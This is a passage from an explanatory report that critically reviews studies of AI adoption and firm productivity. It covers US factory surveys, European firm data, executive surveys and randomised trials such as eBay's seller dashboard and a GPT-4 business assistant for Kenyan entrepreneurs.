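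The older data also show a negative relationship. When the researchers compared each firm with itself between 2012 and 2017, assuming that nobody used AI in 2012, each standard deviation of AI use was associated with 1.9% less value added and 2.6% lower sales. Struggling firms might adopt AI to try to recover, which would produce the same pattern, but the 2021 survey gives little sign of this. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a plant's earlier productivity does not predict its use of AI.

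### Which plants the 44% describes

The study's most striking estimate, a 44% loss of TFP, comes from an instrumental variable. The survey asked managers what had prevented or delayed their use of AI. About 43% cited cost, 28% saw no use for it and 12% cited a lack of AI expertise at the plant. McElheran and colleagues used the absence of this last answer as their instrument. They reasoned that AI skills are specialised and that most managers had taken their jobs before anyone hired plant managers for those skills.

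Plants that did not cite a lack of expertise scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index. They also produced about 6% (0.064 log points) less per worker than otherwise similar plants. Dividing 0.064 by 0.083 gives a fall in labour productivity of 0.77 log points, or 54%, for each standard deviation increase in the AI index. Controlling for capital as well gives the 44% loss of TFP, with a 95% range from 13% to 65%.

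In their April 2025 version, McElheran and colleagues described the same estimate as a loss of over 60 percentage points. The coefficient is −0.587 in logarithms, so TFP falls to 56% of its former level, and the 44% loss given in the December version is correct.

That figure applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on having the skills. They make up about 3% of the sample, or fewer than 900 plants. They are 42% more likely than average to belong to a company with several plants, but 60% less likely to be highly digitalised, so they probably had poorer data to train AI on. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis using a different answer as the instrument, that AI was already in wide or growing use at the plant. The estimated effect on labour productivity was then slightly positive but indistinguishable from zero.

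Even for the 3%, the 54% loss of output per worker is hard to take literally. The same method implies that one standard deviation more AI cut employment by 43%, and a plant with both losses would produce about a quarter of what it did before.

### Whether missing expertise matters in other ways

The method assumes that a lack of AI expertise affects productivity only through the use of AI. Plants without AI skills may also lack other skills, which would make them less productive. But the plants citing a lack of AI expertise were more productive than the rest, so this bias would lead the method to understate the productivity loss from using AI.

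The opposite bias is more worrying. A manager who has looked seriously into AI is more likely to notice and report that the plant lacks the skills for it than one who has never thought about AI. If managers who look into AI also run better plants, plants whose managers report the problem will be more productive for reasons unrelated to AI. Dividing by 0.083 multiplies any such difference by 12, so a gap of about 5% could produce the whole 44%.

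Controls for management practices and education should remove some of this gap. McElheran and colleagues also looked at job shops and single-plant firms, where having the expertise made no difference to AI use. If expertise affected productivity other than through AI use, the difference should still appear there. Plants that didn't cite a lack of expertise were about 2% less productive among job shops and 1% less among single-plant firms, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. But the margin of error was about 6 points either way, so the test could easily have missed a gap of 5%.

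The researchers have become more cautious. The April abstract claimed "causal evidence", whereas the December version describes the instrument as one part of a larger body of evidence and disclaims any definitive causal estimate, though its conclusion still says that AI "robustly causes" the losses. The results without the instrument make a small average loss likely, but the evidence for a loss anywhere near 44% is much weaker.

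### Half-finished goods and robots

A build-up of half-finished goods is a sign of real disruption rather than hidden investment. Using the same instrument, McElheran and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use added $2.9 million to a plant's yearly build-up of half-finished goods, compared with an average build-up of $445,000. They estimated that the same increase raised the number of industrial robots by about half and cut profits by about $11 million, roughly the average plant's entire profit.

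The build-up matters because many American factories use "lean" methods, which keep stocks between machines low so that faults show up quickly. New robots suggest that plants were also rebuilding their production lines. These results support the idea of real disruption, but they are subject to the same weaknesses in the instrument, so they don't independently confirm the 44%.

### Young firms, old firms and the later gains

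The losses fell mainly on older businesses. Among plants at least 25 years old in 2021, the instrument gives a TFP loss of about two-thirds for each standard deviation of AI, while younger plants show no detectable loss. The data on firms, which don't rely on the instrument, show the same pattern on a more believable scale. The coefficients in the study imply roughly these effects for one standard deviation more AI:

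| Age of firm | Change in value added, 2012–2017 | Extra growth in labour productivity, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3% | +1.1% |
| 13 years | 0% | +0.7% |
| 25 years | −2% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4% | 0% |

McElheran and colleagues put the later productivity gain among young businesses at about 2%, but by their coefficients that applies to a firm about one year old. The average firm was 25 years old. Firms that put more weight on entering new markets lost less, while competing on low prices made no detectable difference.

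Firms of all ages that used AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% in revenue and 0.3% in labour productivity, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. This looks like the upward part of a J-curve, but at 0.3% every four years, making up the earlier loss of 1.9% would take more than 20 years. The growth figures also cover only firms that survived to 2021, so they may overstate the recovery. McElheran and colleagues say they can't tell when the returns turn positive overall.

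### The practices that old plants abandoned

Part of the loss at old plants seems to come from dropping management practices that worked. The Census survey scores each plant on whether it tracks performance, sets production targets and makes sure workers know them. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use lowered this score by about 0.8 standard deviations at old plants, and workers reviewed performance figures less and knew less about the targets. In many factories, managers use these routines to learn what line workers have noticed. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play" and causes friction, especially at established firms.

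To estimate how much this mattered, McElheran and colleagues took the value of such practices from an experiment in Indian factories and multiplied it by the fall in the score. The result is a loss of 0.40 in logarithms, about a third of the total loss of 1.13 at old plants. The April version of the paper reported this share. The December version reports about half from the same estimates, because it first converts the two losses to percentages, 32% and 68%.

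The earlier figure is better because successive percentage losses compound. A plant that loses 32% of its TFP and then 52% of the remainder ends up 68% down. The December method would attribute 47% of the total loss to the first and 76% to the second, which adds up to more than 100%.

### Gains at other plants in the same firm

A company can train an AI system at one plant and apply the lessons at its other plants. McElheran and colleagues estimated that AI use at a company's other plants raised a plant's labour productivity by about 40%, holding the plant's own AI use constant.

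The instrument for this estimate looks unreliable. It is the number of the company's other plants that did not cite a lack of AI expertise. Since 88% of plants did not cite it, the number mostly reflects how many plants the company has. The regression controls for whether a company has several plants, but the listed controls do not include the number of plants. Companies with 50 plants may be more productive than companies with two for many reasons, including better brands and cheaper supplies, and the 40% estimate probably reflects some of these advantages.

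### German firms

*Artificial intelligence and firm-level productivity* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2023) covers 5,851 firms in the German innovation survey for 2018, 409 of which used AI. With the same labour, capital and materials, AI users sold about 14% more than other firms. Controlling for industry, age, research, new technology and past spending on software reduced the gap to between 5.5% and 5.7%.

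Czarnitzki and colleagues instrumented AI use with the number of AI users in the firm's industry, the firm's past spending on innovation, and whether staff resistance had held back its innovation projects. The coefficient on AI use then rose above 1, which in a regression on the logarithm of sales means AI more than tripled sales from the same inputs. They call coefficients this high unintuitive. When they gave more weight to the non-users that most resembled AI users, the gain fell to about a third.

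Past spending on innovation is the most doubtful of these instruments. It may have improved a firm's products and processes in ways unrelated to AI, and the study's controls for research and new technology may not capture all of those gains. The estimated effect of AI would then include the rest.

The researchers also related AI use to productivity growth between 2017 and 2018, which controls for lasting differences between firms. AI users' productivity grew 1.2% faster without the instruments and 4.4% to 6.2% faster with them. One year is too short to show a J-curve, and the measure counts any firm using AI by 2018, including those that started years earlier.

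### European and OECD comparisons

The largest European study, *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), used the European Investment Bank's yearly survey of about 12,000 EU firms from 2019 to 2024. Sales per worker were 16% higher at firms using AI than at other firms of similar size and age in the same country, industry and year. The gap fell to 2.8% with controls for assets, profitability, debt and investment.

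To deal with reverse causation, the study matched each EU firm with five American firms of the same size and industry, and with similar investment per worker, innovation, use of bond or share issues, and monitoring of performance. It counted the EU firm as an AI user if most of the five used AI, whether or not the EU firm did. By this measure, AI raised labour productivity by 4.1%. Large firms gained 7.9% and medium-sized ones 4.0%, while firms with fewer than 50 workers showed no detectable gain. Employment did not change, and pay per worker was 3.3% higher. The gains were larger at firms that also invested in software, data and training.

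An EU firm that innovates and monitors its performance is matched with American firms that do the same, and such firms use AI more. The EU firms predicted to use AI therefore tend to be better run. The regression doesn't control for innovation or monitoring, so some of the 4.1% may come from good management rather than AI.

Aldasoro and colleagues hold total assets constant in their regression, so most of the remaining gain should be total factor productivity or unrecorded assets. They attribute the gain to capital deepening because employment did not fall, but that doesn't follow.

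OECD researchers have looked for the same pattern in many countries. Statistical offices rarely let firms' confidential answers leave the country, so Calvino and Fontanelli wrote one program and had local experts run it on each country's official survey. *A portrait of AI adopters across countries*, which covers 11 countries, found that AI users tended to be more productive, especially the largest ones. Much of the advantage seemed to come from digital skills, fast internet connections and other technologies. The OECD's *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (2026) extended the approach to 15 countries and again traced part of the advantage to skills and technology, particularly for AI.

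### Why the signs and sizes differ

| | McElheran and colleagues | Czarnitzki and colleagues | Aldasoro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | US manufacturers | German firms, most industries | EU firms outside finance |
| Years | 2012–2017 and 2021 | 2017–2018 | 2019–2024 |
| What the estimate compares | One standard deviation more AI | Users and non-users | Users and non-users |
| Basic controls | +0.6% | +14% | +16% |
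| Full controls | −1.3% | +5.5% to +5.7% | +2.8% |
| Firm compared with itself | −1.9% | +1.2% | – |
| With instruments or matches | −44% | +4.4% to more than triple | +4.1% |

With full controls and no instrumental variables, every estimate lies between −2% and +6%. The extreme estimates all use instrumental variables. The German instruments probably favour innovative firms, which pushes the estimate up. The American instrument may pick out plants whose managers had paid little attention to AI, which pushes the estimate down.

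Some of the remaining difference comes from the controls available to the researchers. Each estimate shrinks as they add controls, and only the American study has detailed data on management practices. It also controls for predictive analytics, while the European survey covers AI and big data analytics in a single question. Under that broad definition, 34% of American firms count as AI users. In earlier studies, analytics alone raised productivity by a few per cent, so it could account for much of the European gain.

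Firms in these samples also use AI for different purposes. About 60% of the German users had built it into their products or services, which can raise sales without changing a production line. The American study covers only manufacturers, where using AI often means rearranging machines and stock. Firm size also matters. Many of the American plants lack the data and money of the large listed firms that grew after hiring AI staff in the 2010s, and the smaller European firms didn't gain either.

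The timing of adoption may matter most, and it is the hardest to check. McElheran and colleagues don't know the year each plant adopted AI, and the European study records only whether a firm uses it. Suppose AI makes a firm 6% less productive than it would otherwise be for the first two years and 4% more productive after that. The average effect is −1% if half the users are in their first two years, and +2% if only a fifth are. AI will therefore look worse in a survey taken while adoption is rising quickly than in one taken a few years later, even if it affects every firm in the same way over time.

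## What executives report about returns from AI

Most of the government survey data on AI and productivity predate the rapid spread of generative AI. Asking executives how much AI has changed their firms' sales and staffing is a quicker way to learn what has happened since. Executives know what AI their firms bought and how the firms use it, but they have to guess what sales would have been without it, because company accounts don't record that.

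### Nine in ten see no effect yet

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks run three of the four panels. Staff recruit the American and British executives by telephone, confirm their identities and do not pay them. The researchers consider this recruitment method an advantage because impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of groups like senior executives.

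On average, 69% of firms used some form of AI, from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. That is well above most official adoption rates, probably in part because the average gives more weight to firms with more employees. The executives themselves used AI for only about 1.5 hours a week, and 28% didn't use it at all.

More than 90% of executives said AI had not changed their firm's employment over the past three years, and 89% said it had not changed sales per employee. The average gain in sales per employee was 0.29% over the three years. For the next three years, the same executives forecast a 1.4% gain in sales per employee and a 0.7% fall in employment.

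These averages are estimated from answers in broad ranges. Executives could choose no effect, a small effect (under 5%) or a large one (over 5%), and the researchers counted a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. Asked about productivity over the next three years, 60% of executives expected no effect, 25% a small gain and 12% a large one. The small gains add about 0.6 percentage points to the average and the large gains add 0.9, while the few executives who expected a fall bring the total down to about 1.4%. If those expecting a large gain meant 15%, the average would be about 2.3%, so the forecast depends heavily on the value the researchers chose for a large effect.

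Light use could explain why the effect so far is small. American employees in a parallel survey reported using AI for about 1.8 hours a week. If AI makes those hours 20% more productive, output over a 40-hour week rises by about 0.9%, and the firm gains only if workers use the saved time well and customers buy what they produce.

### What finance chiefs plan to spend

Baslandze and colleagues' survey of finance executives shows that most AI budgets are small. About 59% of the firms had spent money on AI in 2025, and 85% expected to in 2026. The median 2026 budget was $12,500 for firms with fewer than 500 workers and $300,000 for larger firms, according to the May 2026 version of their paper. Smaller firms planned to spend more per worker, with a median of $357 compared with $258 at larger ones. About 30% of the larger firms planned to spend more than $1 million.

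Firms that had spent nothing on AI in 2025 most often said that the technology was too immature (42%), that their workers lacked training (36%) or that they worried about privacy and security (36%).

### Two answers from the same executives

Baslandze and colleagues measured AI's effect on labour productivity in two ways. First, they asked executives directly how much AI had changed output per worker. The average answer was a gain of 1.8% in 2025. Second, they worked out a figure from the executives' separate answers about revenue and employment:

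implied productivity gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

Here too the executives chose from ranges, and the researchers used the middle of each. An increase of 1% to 5% counts as 3%, one of 5.1% to 10% as about 7.5%, and "little to no change" as zero. If an executive says that AI raised revenue by 1% to 5% and cut employment by 1% to 5%, the implied gain is 3 − (−3), or 6%. If another says that output per worker rose by 1% to 5% but revenue and employment barely changed, the stated gain is 3% and the implied gain is zero.

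On average, the implied gain for 2025 was 0.6%, a third of the stated one. It was about 0.8% in high-skill services, particularly finance, and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. For 2026 the executives forecast a stated gain of 3.0% and an implied gain of 1.8%. The average answers by size of firm show where the figures come from:

| Change due to AI | Small firms, 2025 | Small firms, 2026 forecast | Large firms, 2025 | Large firms, 2026 forecast |
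|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, as stated | +1.7% | +3.0% | +2.1% | +3.1% |
| Revenue | +0.5% | +1.8% | +1.0% | +1.8% |
| Employment | 0.0% | +0.1% | 0.0% | −0.7% |
| Revenue minus employment | +0.5% | +1.7% | +1.0% | +2.5% |
| Book value of equipment, software and other intangibles | +0.3% | +0.7% | +0.6% | +1.1% |

(The paper's own implied gains for 2026 are 1.6% for small firms and 2.4% for large ones. They differ slightly from the subtraction here, probably because some executives skipped a question.)

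In 2025, the whole implied gain came from revenue. Large firms expected job cuts to supply more than a quarter of theirs in 2026.

### Why extra capital explains so little

The last row of the table shows why capital deepening made up only about 15% of the implied gain. At small firms in 2025, AI raised recorded capital by 0.3% and left employment unchanged, so capital per worker rose by 0.3%. The researchers give capital a weight of 0.3 in finance and high-skill services, so this increase accounts for about 0.1 points of the 0.5-point productivity gain.

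Executives may not know how their accountants record AI, so the researchers also estimated the new capital from AI budgets, counting only hardware and systems developed in-house. By this method, capital deepening accounted for 16% of the gain in 2025 and 24% of the gain forecast for 2026. In the computer boom of the 1990s, capital deepening and TFP contributed about equally, because firms had to buy computers to benefit from them.

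Most firms now rent AI. In the Richmond Fed's *What CFOs Say About AI Adoption* (2026), John Graham of Duke University, who directs the CFO survey, compares this arrangement to Netflix. A few very large companies pay for the data centres, and everyone else pays a subscription. Capital deepening therefore happens mainly at the companies that supply AI, and the survey was not designed to study those companies.

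### Late sales, optimism or rounding

Baslandze and colleagues liken the gap between the stated and implied gains to the Solow paradox and attribute it mainly to delay. Graham gives the example of a firm that spends the first half of 2026 training its staff, makes more products in the second half and sells many of them only in 2027. In all four broad sectors, the stated gain for 2025 roughly equals the implied gain forecast for 2026, as it would if sales followed output by a year. But this match is weak evidence, because both numbers come from the same people answering the same questionnaire, and one is a forecast.

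The delay is also more plausible for a factory than for a bank because a factory, unlike a service firm, can store output it hasn't sold. Yet finance and high-skill services have the largest implied gains. When a service firm's staff finish their work sooner, the firm gains spare capacity, but its output per worker rises only if it finds more clients or employs fewer people.

Optimism is the main rival explanation, and Baslandze and colleagues list it among the limits of their survey. An executive who approved an AI budget has a reason to think that it worked. Several of their results fit this:

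- Executives who called production efficiency a very important reason for buying AI stated gains about 1.1 points higher in 2025, but their implied gains were no higher.
- Executives who wanted AI to help them reach or serve customers had implied gains about 0.8 points higher, but their stated gains were no higher.
- Among firms that spent money on AI in 2025, those that spent more did not have detectably larger gains of either kind, although executives expected that they would in 2026.

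The first two results suggest that some executives credit AI with the benefits they bought it to provide. The same results could also appear if production savings take longer to affect sales than better customer service does. The third result is weaker evidence because the budgets are in total dollars, which partly reflect firm size.

The forecast returns also look too high. The median firm had revenue of $46 million and planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. If its revenue rose by the average forecast of 1.8%, it would gain about $830,000, or 24 times its AI budget. Either the forecasts are too high or the budget leaves out most of the cost, such as the time staff spend learning the tools. Similarly, the finding that each dollar of computers was associated with more than $10 of market value turned out to reflect mostly unrecorded spending.

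Rounding may explain part of the gap, even without any delay or optimism. If AI raised a firm's revenue by 0.9% and cut its employment by 0.9%, output per worker rose by about 1.8%. The executive would correctly choose "1% to 5%" for output per worker, which counts as 3%, and "little to no change" for revenue and employment, which makes the implied gain zero. Baslandze and colleagues still found a gap when they repeated the analysis with the bottom and top of each range, but that check doesn't help much if small changes count as zero.

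The wording of the question matters at least as much. American executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey, asked about sales per employee, reported a gain of only 0.24% over three years. The finance executives, asked about output per worker, reported 1.8% in a single year. The two samples differ, but not enough to plausibly explain so large a gap. "Output per worker" probably makes people think of how fast they write reports, while "sales per employee" makes them think of the firm's accounts. The lower figures are a better guide to whether AI has paid off so far, although they also rest on executives' guesses about what AI did.

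### How good executives' forecasts have been

Both teams checked whether the executives they surveyed can predict ordinary business results. Baslandze and colleagues compared year-ahead forecasts of sales, prices, wages and unit costs with what the same firms later reported for 2022 to 2025. The forecasts were close to the results when averaged by industry and year. However, finance executives missed the strong recovery in sales in 2021.

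Yotzov and colleagues also describe their executives' forecasts as accurate, but their charts show that forecasts tracked results less closely for individual firms. Across nearly 36,000 sales forecasts, a firm that expected 10 points more growth than another grew only about 5 points more on average. The result for employment was similar. Random error in the forecasts would produce this pattern even if the average forecast were accurate, because errors in both directions can cancel out. Given this pattern, a firm that forecasts an unusually large gain will probably get a less unusual one.

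This record only modestly supports the AI forecasts. The tests cover results that firms measure every year, so executives learn from their mistakes. But a firm never sees what its sales would have been without AI, so an executive can be wrong about AI's effect for years without finding out. The tests also cover forecasts only one year ahead, while Yotzov and colleagues asked for three-year forecasts.

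American executives forecast a three-year gain of 2.25%, more than nine times what they reported for the previous three years. American employees, asked the same questions, reported a past gain of 0.5% and forecast 0.9%. They also expected AI to add jobs at their firms, while the executives expected it to cut them. British executives reported a gain of 0.29% over the previous three years, but raised their three-year forecast from 1.5% in early 2025 to 1.9% around the end of the year. Their own results so far don't justify a higher forecast, though better AI models could.

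### Whether firms are meeting their 2026 forecasts

The finance executives' forecasts run to about the end of 2026, so a full comparison is not yet possible. Yotzov and colleagues planned to repeat their survey every six months, starting between May and July 2026, and to add Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea. As of early December 2026, neither team appears to have published new results on AI's effects.

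Other surveys since mid-2026 are more upbeat but less precise. *CFO Profit Optimism Reaches Record High, Despite Economic Issues* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that finance chiefs were more confident than ever about profit growth and that AI was delivering returns. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, although AI's effects aren't clear in aggregate data. Companies have an incentive to tell investors that their AI spending is working.

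Executives have become more worried about the cost of AI. *CFOs spending heavily on AI* (Cohn, 2026) reports that many finance leaders feared going over budget on AI. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) reports that most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use that exceeded approved cost limits.

Such overruns would not show up in either survey's productivity figures, because revenue per worker does not account for AI spending. Suppose a firm budgets $300,000 for AI and expects it to bring in $1 million of extra sales, which cost $600,000 to supply. The expected profit is $100,000. If the AI bill comes to $500,000 instead, the firm loses $100,000 on the investment, but its revenue per worker still rises as forecast.

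Profit is therefore a useful second measure. *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August by the consultancy McKinsey, found that the share of surveyed companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit was flat at 37%. McKinsey sells advice on AI, and its surveys tend to find more AI use than others do. *The state of AI in 2025*, published in November 2025, put the share of organisations using AI at 88%, against Yotzov and colleagues' 69%. Such a bias would make the 37% too high, but it would not easily explain why the share was flat. The figure does not measure the size of the effect, so profits could still have risen at the firms that were already benefiting.

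## Experiments that gave firms data tools or AI

In a randomised experiment, researchers give a tool to firms chosen by lottery and use the other firms' sales, rather than executives' guesses, to estimate what sales would have been without it. Well-run and fast-growing firms are about equally common in both groups, so differences in management or earlier growth can't explain a later gap in sales.

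### A dashboard for eBay sellers

In 2016 eBay introduced Seller Hub, a page that shows sellers how their sales are changing, how many shoppers see their listings and how many buy. It invited its business sellers in seven groups between 12 May and 8 August, assigning them by the last two digits of a scrambled version of their ID, which works like a lottery. In *Helping Small Businesses become more Data-Driven*, Bar-Gill, Brynjolfsson and Hak (2023) tracked 184,222 of these sellers weekly from March until just before the last group got access. Most sold between $10,000 and $100,000 a year.

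Access raised weekly sales by 3.6% on average, with a 95% range of about 2.6% to 4.6%. The gain was about 3% in the first three weeks and 6% to 8% from the sixth week on.

Only about a quarter of the sellers used Seller Hub during the study. If the whole gain came from them, they gained an average of 12.5%. Bar-Gill and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, because the invitation may also have prompted other sellers to make better use of tools they already had. Their results suggest the true figure is well below 12.5%. Two-thirds of the users signed up within a week of their invitation, and these sellers gained only 3.7%. The other third would have had to gain about 30% to bring the average up to 12.5%.

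The measure of sales may also have inflated the 3.6%. Sellers sold nothing in about a quarter of the weekly records, so the researchers added one dollar to every week's sales before taking logarithms. A seller who went from nothing to a single $50 sale therefore counts as a 51-fold increase. With one cent added instead, the same sale would have counted as a 5,000-fold increase. The number of items sold rose by only 1.3% and average prices didn't change, so total revenue may have risen by less than 3.6%.

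Sellers gained about 15% in weeks when they mainly sold standardised goods, such as books, electronics and car parts, and about 1% in other weeks. This split is unreliable because it depends on what each seller sold that week, which Seller Hub could affect. If the pattern is real, it suggests that some of the gain came from rivals, since a shopper who wants a particular phone can easily switch sellers. Those rivals included the sellers still waiting for access, who were the comparison group, so their losses would inflate the estimate.

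### Retailers that chose a dashboard

In *The Value of Descriptive Analytics*, Berman and Israeli (2022) found larger gains. They studied more than 1,500 online shops that adopted an analytics dashboard at different times, and estimated that it raised average weekly revenue by 4% to 10%. Only shops that used the dashboard gained. Changes in prices or better-targeted advertising did not explain the increase. It was more consistent with shops adding technology to find new customers and personalise their websites.

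The shops' start dates were not randomly assigned, so some may have bought the dashboard as part of a planned expansion. Comparing them with shops that bought the dashboard but ignored it does little to rule this out, because owners who ignored it were probably less ambitious.

The estimate also changed a lot between versions. An early abstract, *The Added Value of Data Analytics*, reported a gain of 8% to 29% in monthly revenue, and a later draft, *The Value of Data Analytics* (2019), reported 13% to 20% in weekly revenue. The published study used a newer statistical method and more shops. Its figures are the most credible of the three, but they are weaker evidence than the eBay trial because the result depends so much on the method.

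### AI advice for Kenyan entrepreneurs

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI can help people run a business. The researchers built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4 model that answered questions over WhatsApp, usually with three to five practical suggestions. The 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs in the trial ran businesses such as food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. The typical participant was 26 and had been in business for a year, and profits averaged about $120 a month. In 2023 the researchers randomly selected 322 of them to receive the assistant and gave the other 318 a standard business guide. They then surveyed everyone four times over about two months.

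On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. The main estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations in an index of revenue and profit, with a 95% range from −0.06 to 0.16. Because profits vary so much among these businesses, that range is equivalent to anything from roughly a 7% fall to a 17% rise in average monthly profit. The trial therefore can't rule out an average gain as large as those in the dashboard studies.

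The average combines a loss and a probable gain. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had performed below the median before the trial did about 8% worse with the assistant, and those above the median did about 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger. After Otis and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, the loss remained significant at the 5% level, while the gain was significant only at the 10% level. They had planned the comparison between strong and weak businesses in advance rather than finding it by searching the data. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports similar figures.

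The stronger and weaker entrepreneurs asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The weaker ones were more likely to cut prices or advertise than their counterparts without the assistant. A shop that buys items for 70 shillings each and sells 100 a month at 100 shillings makes a profit of 3,000 shillings. If it cuts the price to 90, it has to sell 150 items to earn the same. The stronger entrepreneurs made changes that suited their own business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

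Better models might give better advice than GPT-4 did in 2023. But the entrepreneurs would still have to choose among the suggestions, and the average user received nearly two dozen.

### Seven trials at one online retailer

Large companies can also randomise AI among their customers. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven such trials from September 2023 to June 2024 at a platform that sells goods to shoppers in more than 100 countries. Five of them measured sales. The 95% ranges here follow from the study's standard errors:

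| Use of AI | What the comparison group got | Length | Effect on sales | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A message that no help was available | Two months | +16.3% | 5% to 28% |
| Interpreting and translating searches | Basic translation | Nine days per language | +2.9% | 0.1% to 5.7% |
| Writing product descriptions | Existing descriptions, if any | One week per language | +2.1% | 0.4% to 3.7% |
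| Personalised phone notifications | About 2,000 messages written by staff | One day | +1.6% | −5% to 8% |
| Rewriting product titles for Google adverts | Sellers' own titles | Twelve days | −4.5% | −12% to 3% |

The differences depend largely on what the AI replaced. The chatbot's 16.3% gain is relative to no help. A chatbot that could pass difficult questions to a human had a gain of 11.5% over human agents alone, which was only borderline significant. AI descriptions raised sales by 6.5% for products whose existing description had fewer than 50 words, and had no detectable effect on the others. Less experienced shoppers responded most. Shoppers did not return more goods, so the AI doesn't seem to have led them to buy things they regretted.

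Fang and colleagues add up the four positive effects and estimate that AI brings in about $5 a year per customer. That is probably too high for the platform as a whole. They assume that a typical customer asks the chatbot a question every two months, but the chatbot trial included only people who had asked one. They also apply the search result to everyone, although the search trial covered only Arabic, Japanese and Polish, which the old system handled poorly. And they leave out the adverts, where the estimated effect was negative.

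The $5 per customer is also revenue, not profit. If the platform earns 10 cents on each extra dollar of sales, it makes 50 cents per customer and has to pay for the AI out of that. By mid-2025 its systems were sending more than a billion requests a day to AI models.

### Why faster work need not raise a firm's output

Fang and colleagues contrast the 2% to 3% gains they found with much larger ones in studies of individual workers, such as 15% in customer support and 55.8% in programming. The gains of individual workers may not reach the firm, because each worker does only part of the work behind a sale. Suppose a software company takes four days to write the code for a new feature and six to agree on the design, review the code and test it. If AI cuts the coding time by 56%, the feature takes 7.8 days instead of ten, a saving of 22%. If the person who reviews the code was already fully booked,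 the company delivers no more than before. Delivering more raises revenue only if customers will pay for the extra features. In customer support, where customers decide how many requests to send, agents who work 15% faster let the company manage with 87 people instead of 100, or leave it with spare capacity. If its rivals buy the same tool, competition may force them all to pass the savings on to customers.

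Firms may be able to avoid some of these bottlenecks by reorganising the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps, in which AI can take over several neighbouring steps. In the model, productivity doesn't rise in proportion to the quality of the AI. This is plausible partly because a person who has to check the AI's work after every step loses much of the time saved. Better AI might therefore bring little gain until it can handle several steps without a check, and then a large one.

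### Start-ups that learned where to use AI

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) tested whether firms gain more when they learn where in their business to use AI. All 515 start-ups in the ten-week programme received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A random half also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. The trial therefore measures the value of knowing how to use AI, not the value of AI itself.

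The start-ups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the other start-ups, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and had 1.9 times the revenue. Their demand for outside investment was 39.5% lower, and their demand for staff was about the same.

The revenue figure is the least reliable, because the gains were concentrated among the top tenth of firms. Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* describes one start-up that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the programme by automating how it classified, checked and priced bids. If the other start-ups averaged $1,000, six firms like this one among the roughly 255 that studied the cases would raise the group's average to 1.9 times that amount. Random assignment can easily put a few exceptional firms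 in one group, so such an average could be very different if the trial were repeated. The increases in AI uses and completed tasks are less vulnerable to this problem.

According to the Thinking Aides blog post *The Mapping Problem*, founders also reported their own progress in weekly surveys, and the trial counted tasks without measuring how well the start-ups did them. Founders who had just heard about other companies' successes with AI may have looked harder for AI uses to report.

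### What the trials leave out

Random assignment rules out reverse causation, while regressions can only reduce it. The eBay trial shows that a data tool can raise small firms' sales, though the exact size of the increase is in doubt. The Kenyan trial shows that access to AI can make some firms worse off. Unlike the American factory study, it does not rely on a questionable instrumental variable.

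The trials gave firms finished tools, built by specialists whom eBay, the retailer or the researchers had already paid. None randomly assigned engineers or data scientists. A typical small seller in the eBay study had sales of about $31,000 a year, so a 3.6% gain is worth about $1,100 in annual revenue, far too little to pay for an analyst. eBay could afford to build the dashboard because it spread the cost over many thousands of sellers. The trials therefore provide little evidence on whether a firm should hire its own specialists.

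It would also be hard to run such trials on large firms. If their yearly sales growth typically varied by 20 percentage points for unrelated reasons, researchers would need about 16 × (20/3)², or roughly 710, firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3% gain. Few large firms would let a lottery decide whether they could use AI. The retailer avoided this problem by comparing its own customers, but the results come from one company, whose managers chose the uses of AI they thought most promising. Two of the study's five researchers were consultants to the company at the time, and another worked there.

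The randomised trials lasted no more than about three months, while the gains from computers took five to seven years to build up. In the eBay study, the gain was still growing when the data ended. But a short trial could overstate the benefit if customers respond to a feature because it is new, or if rivals soon copy it.

Effects on market value are even harder to measure in these experiments. Kenyan food stalls and young start-ups have no share price, and the retailer's share price reflects the whole company, not just the part whose customers saw the chatbot.
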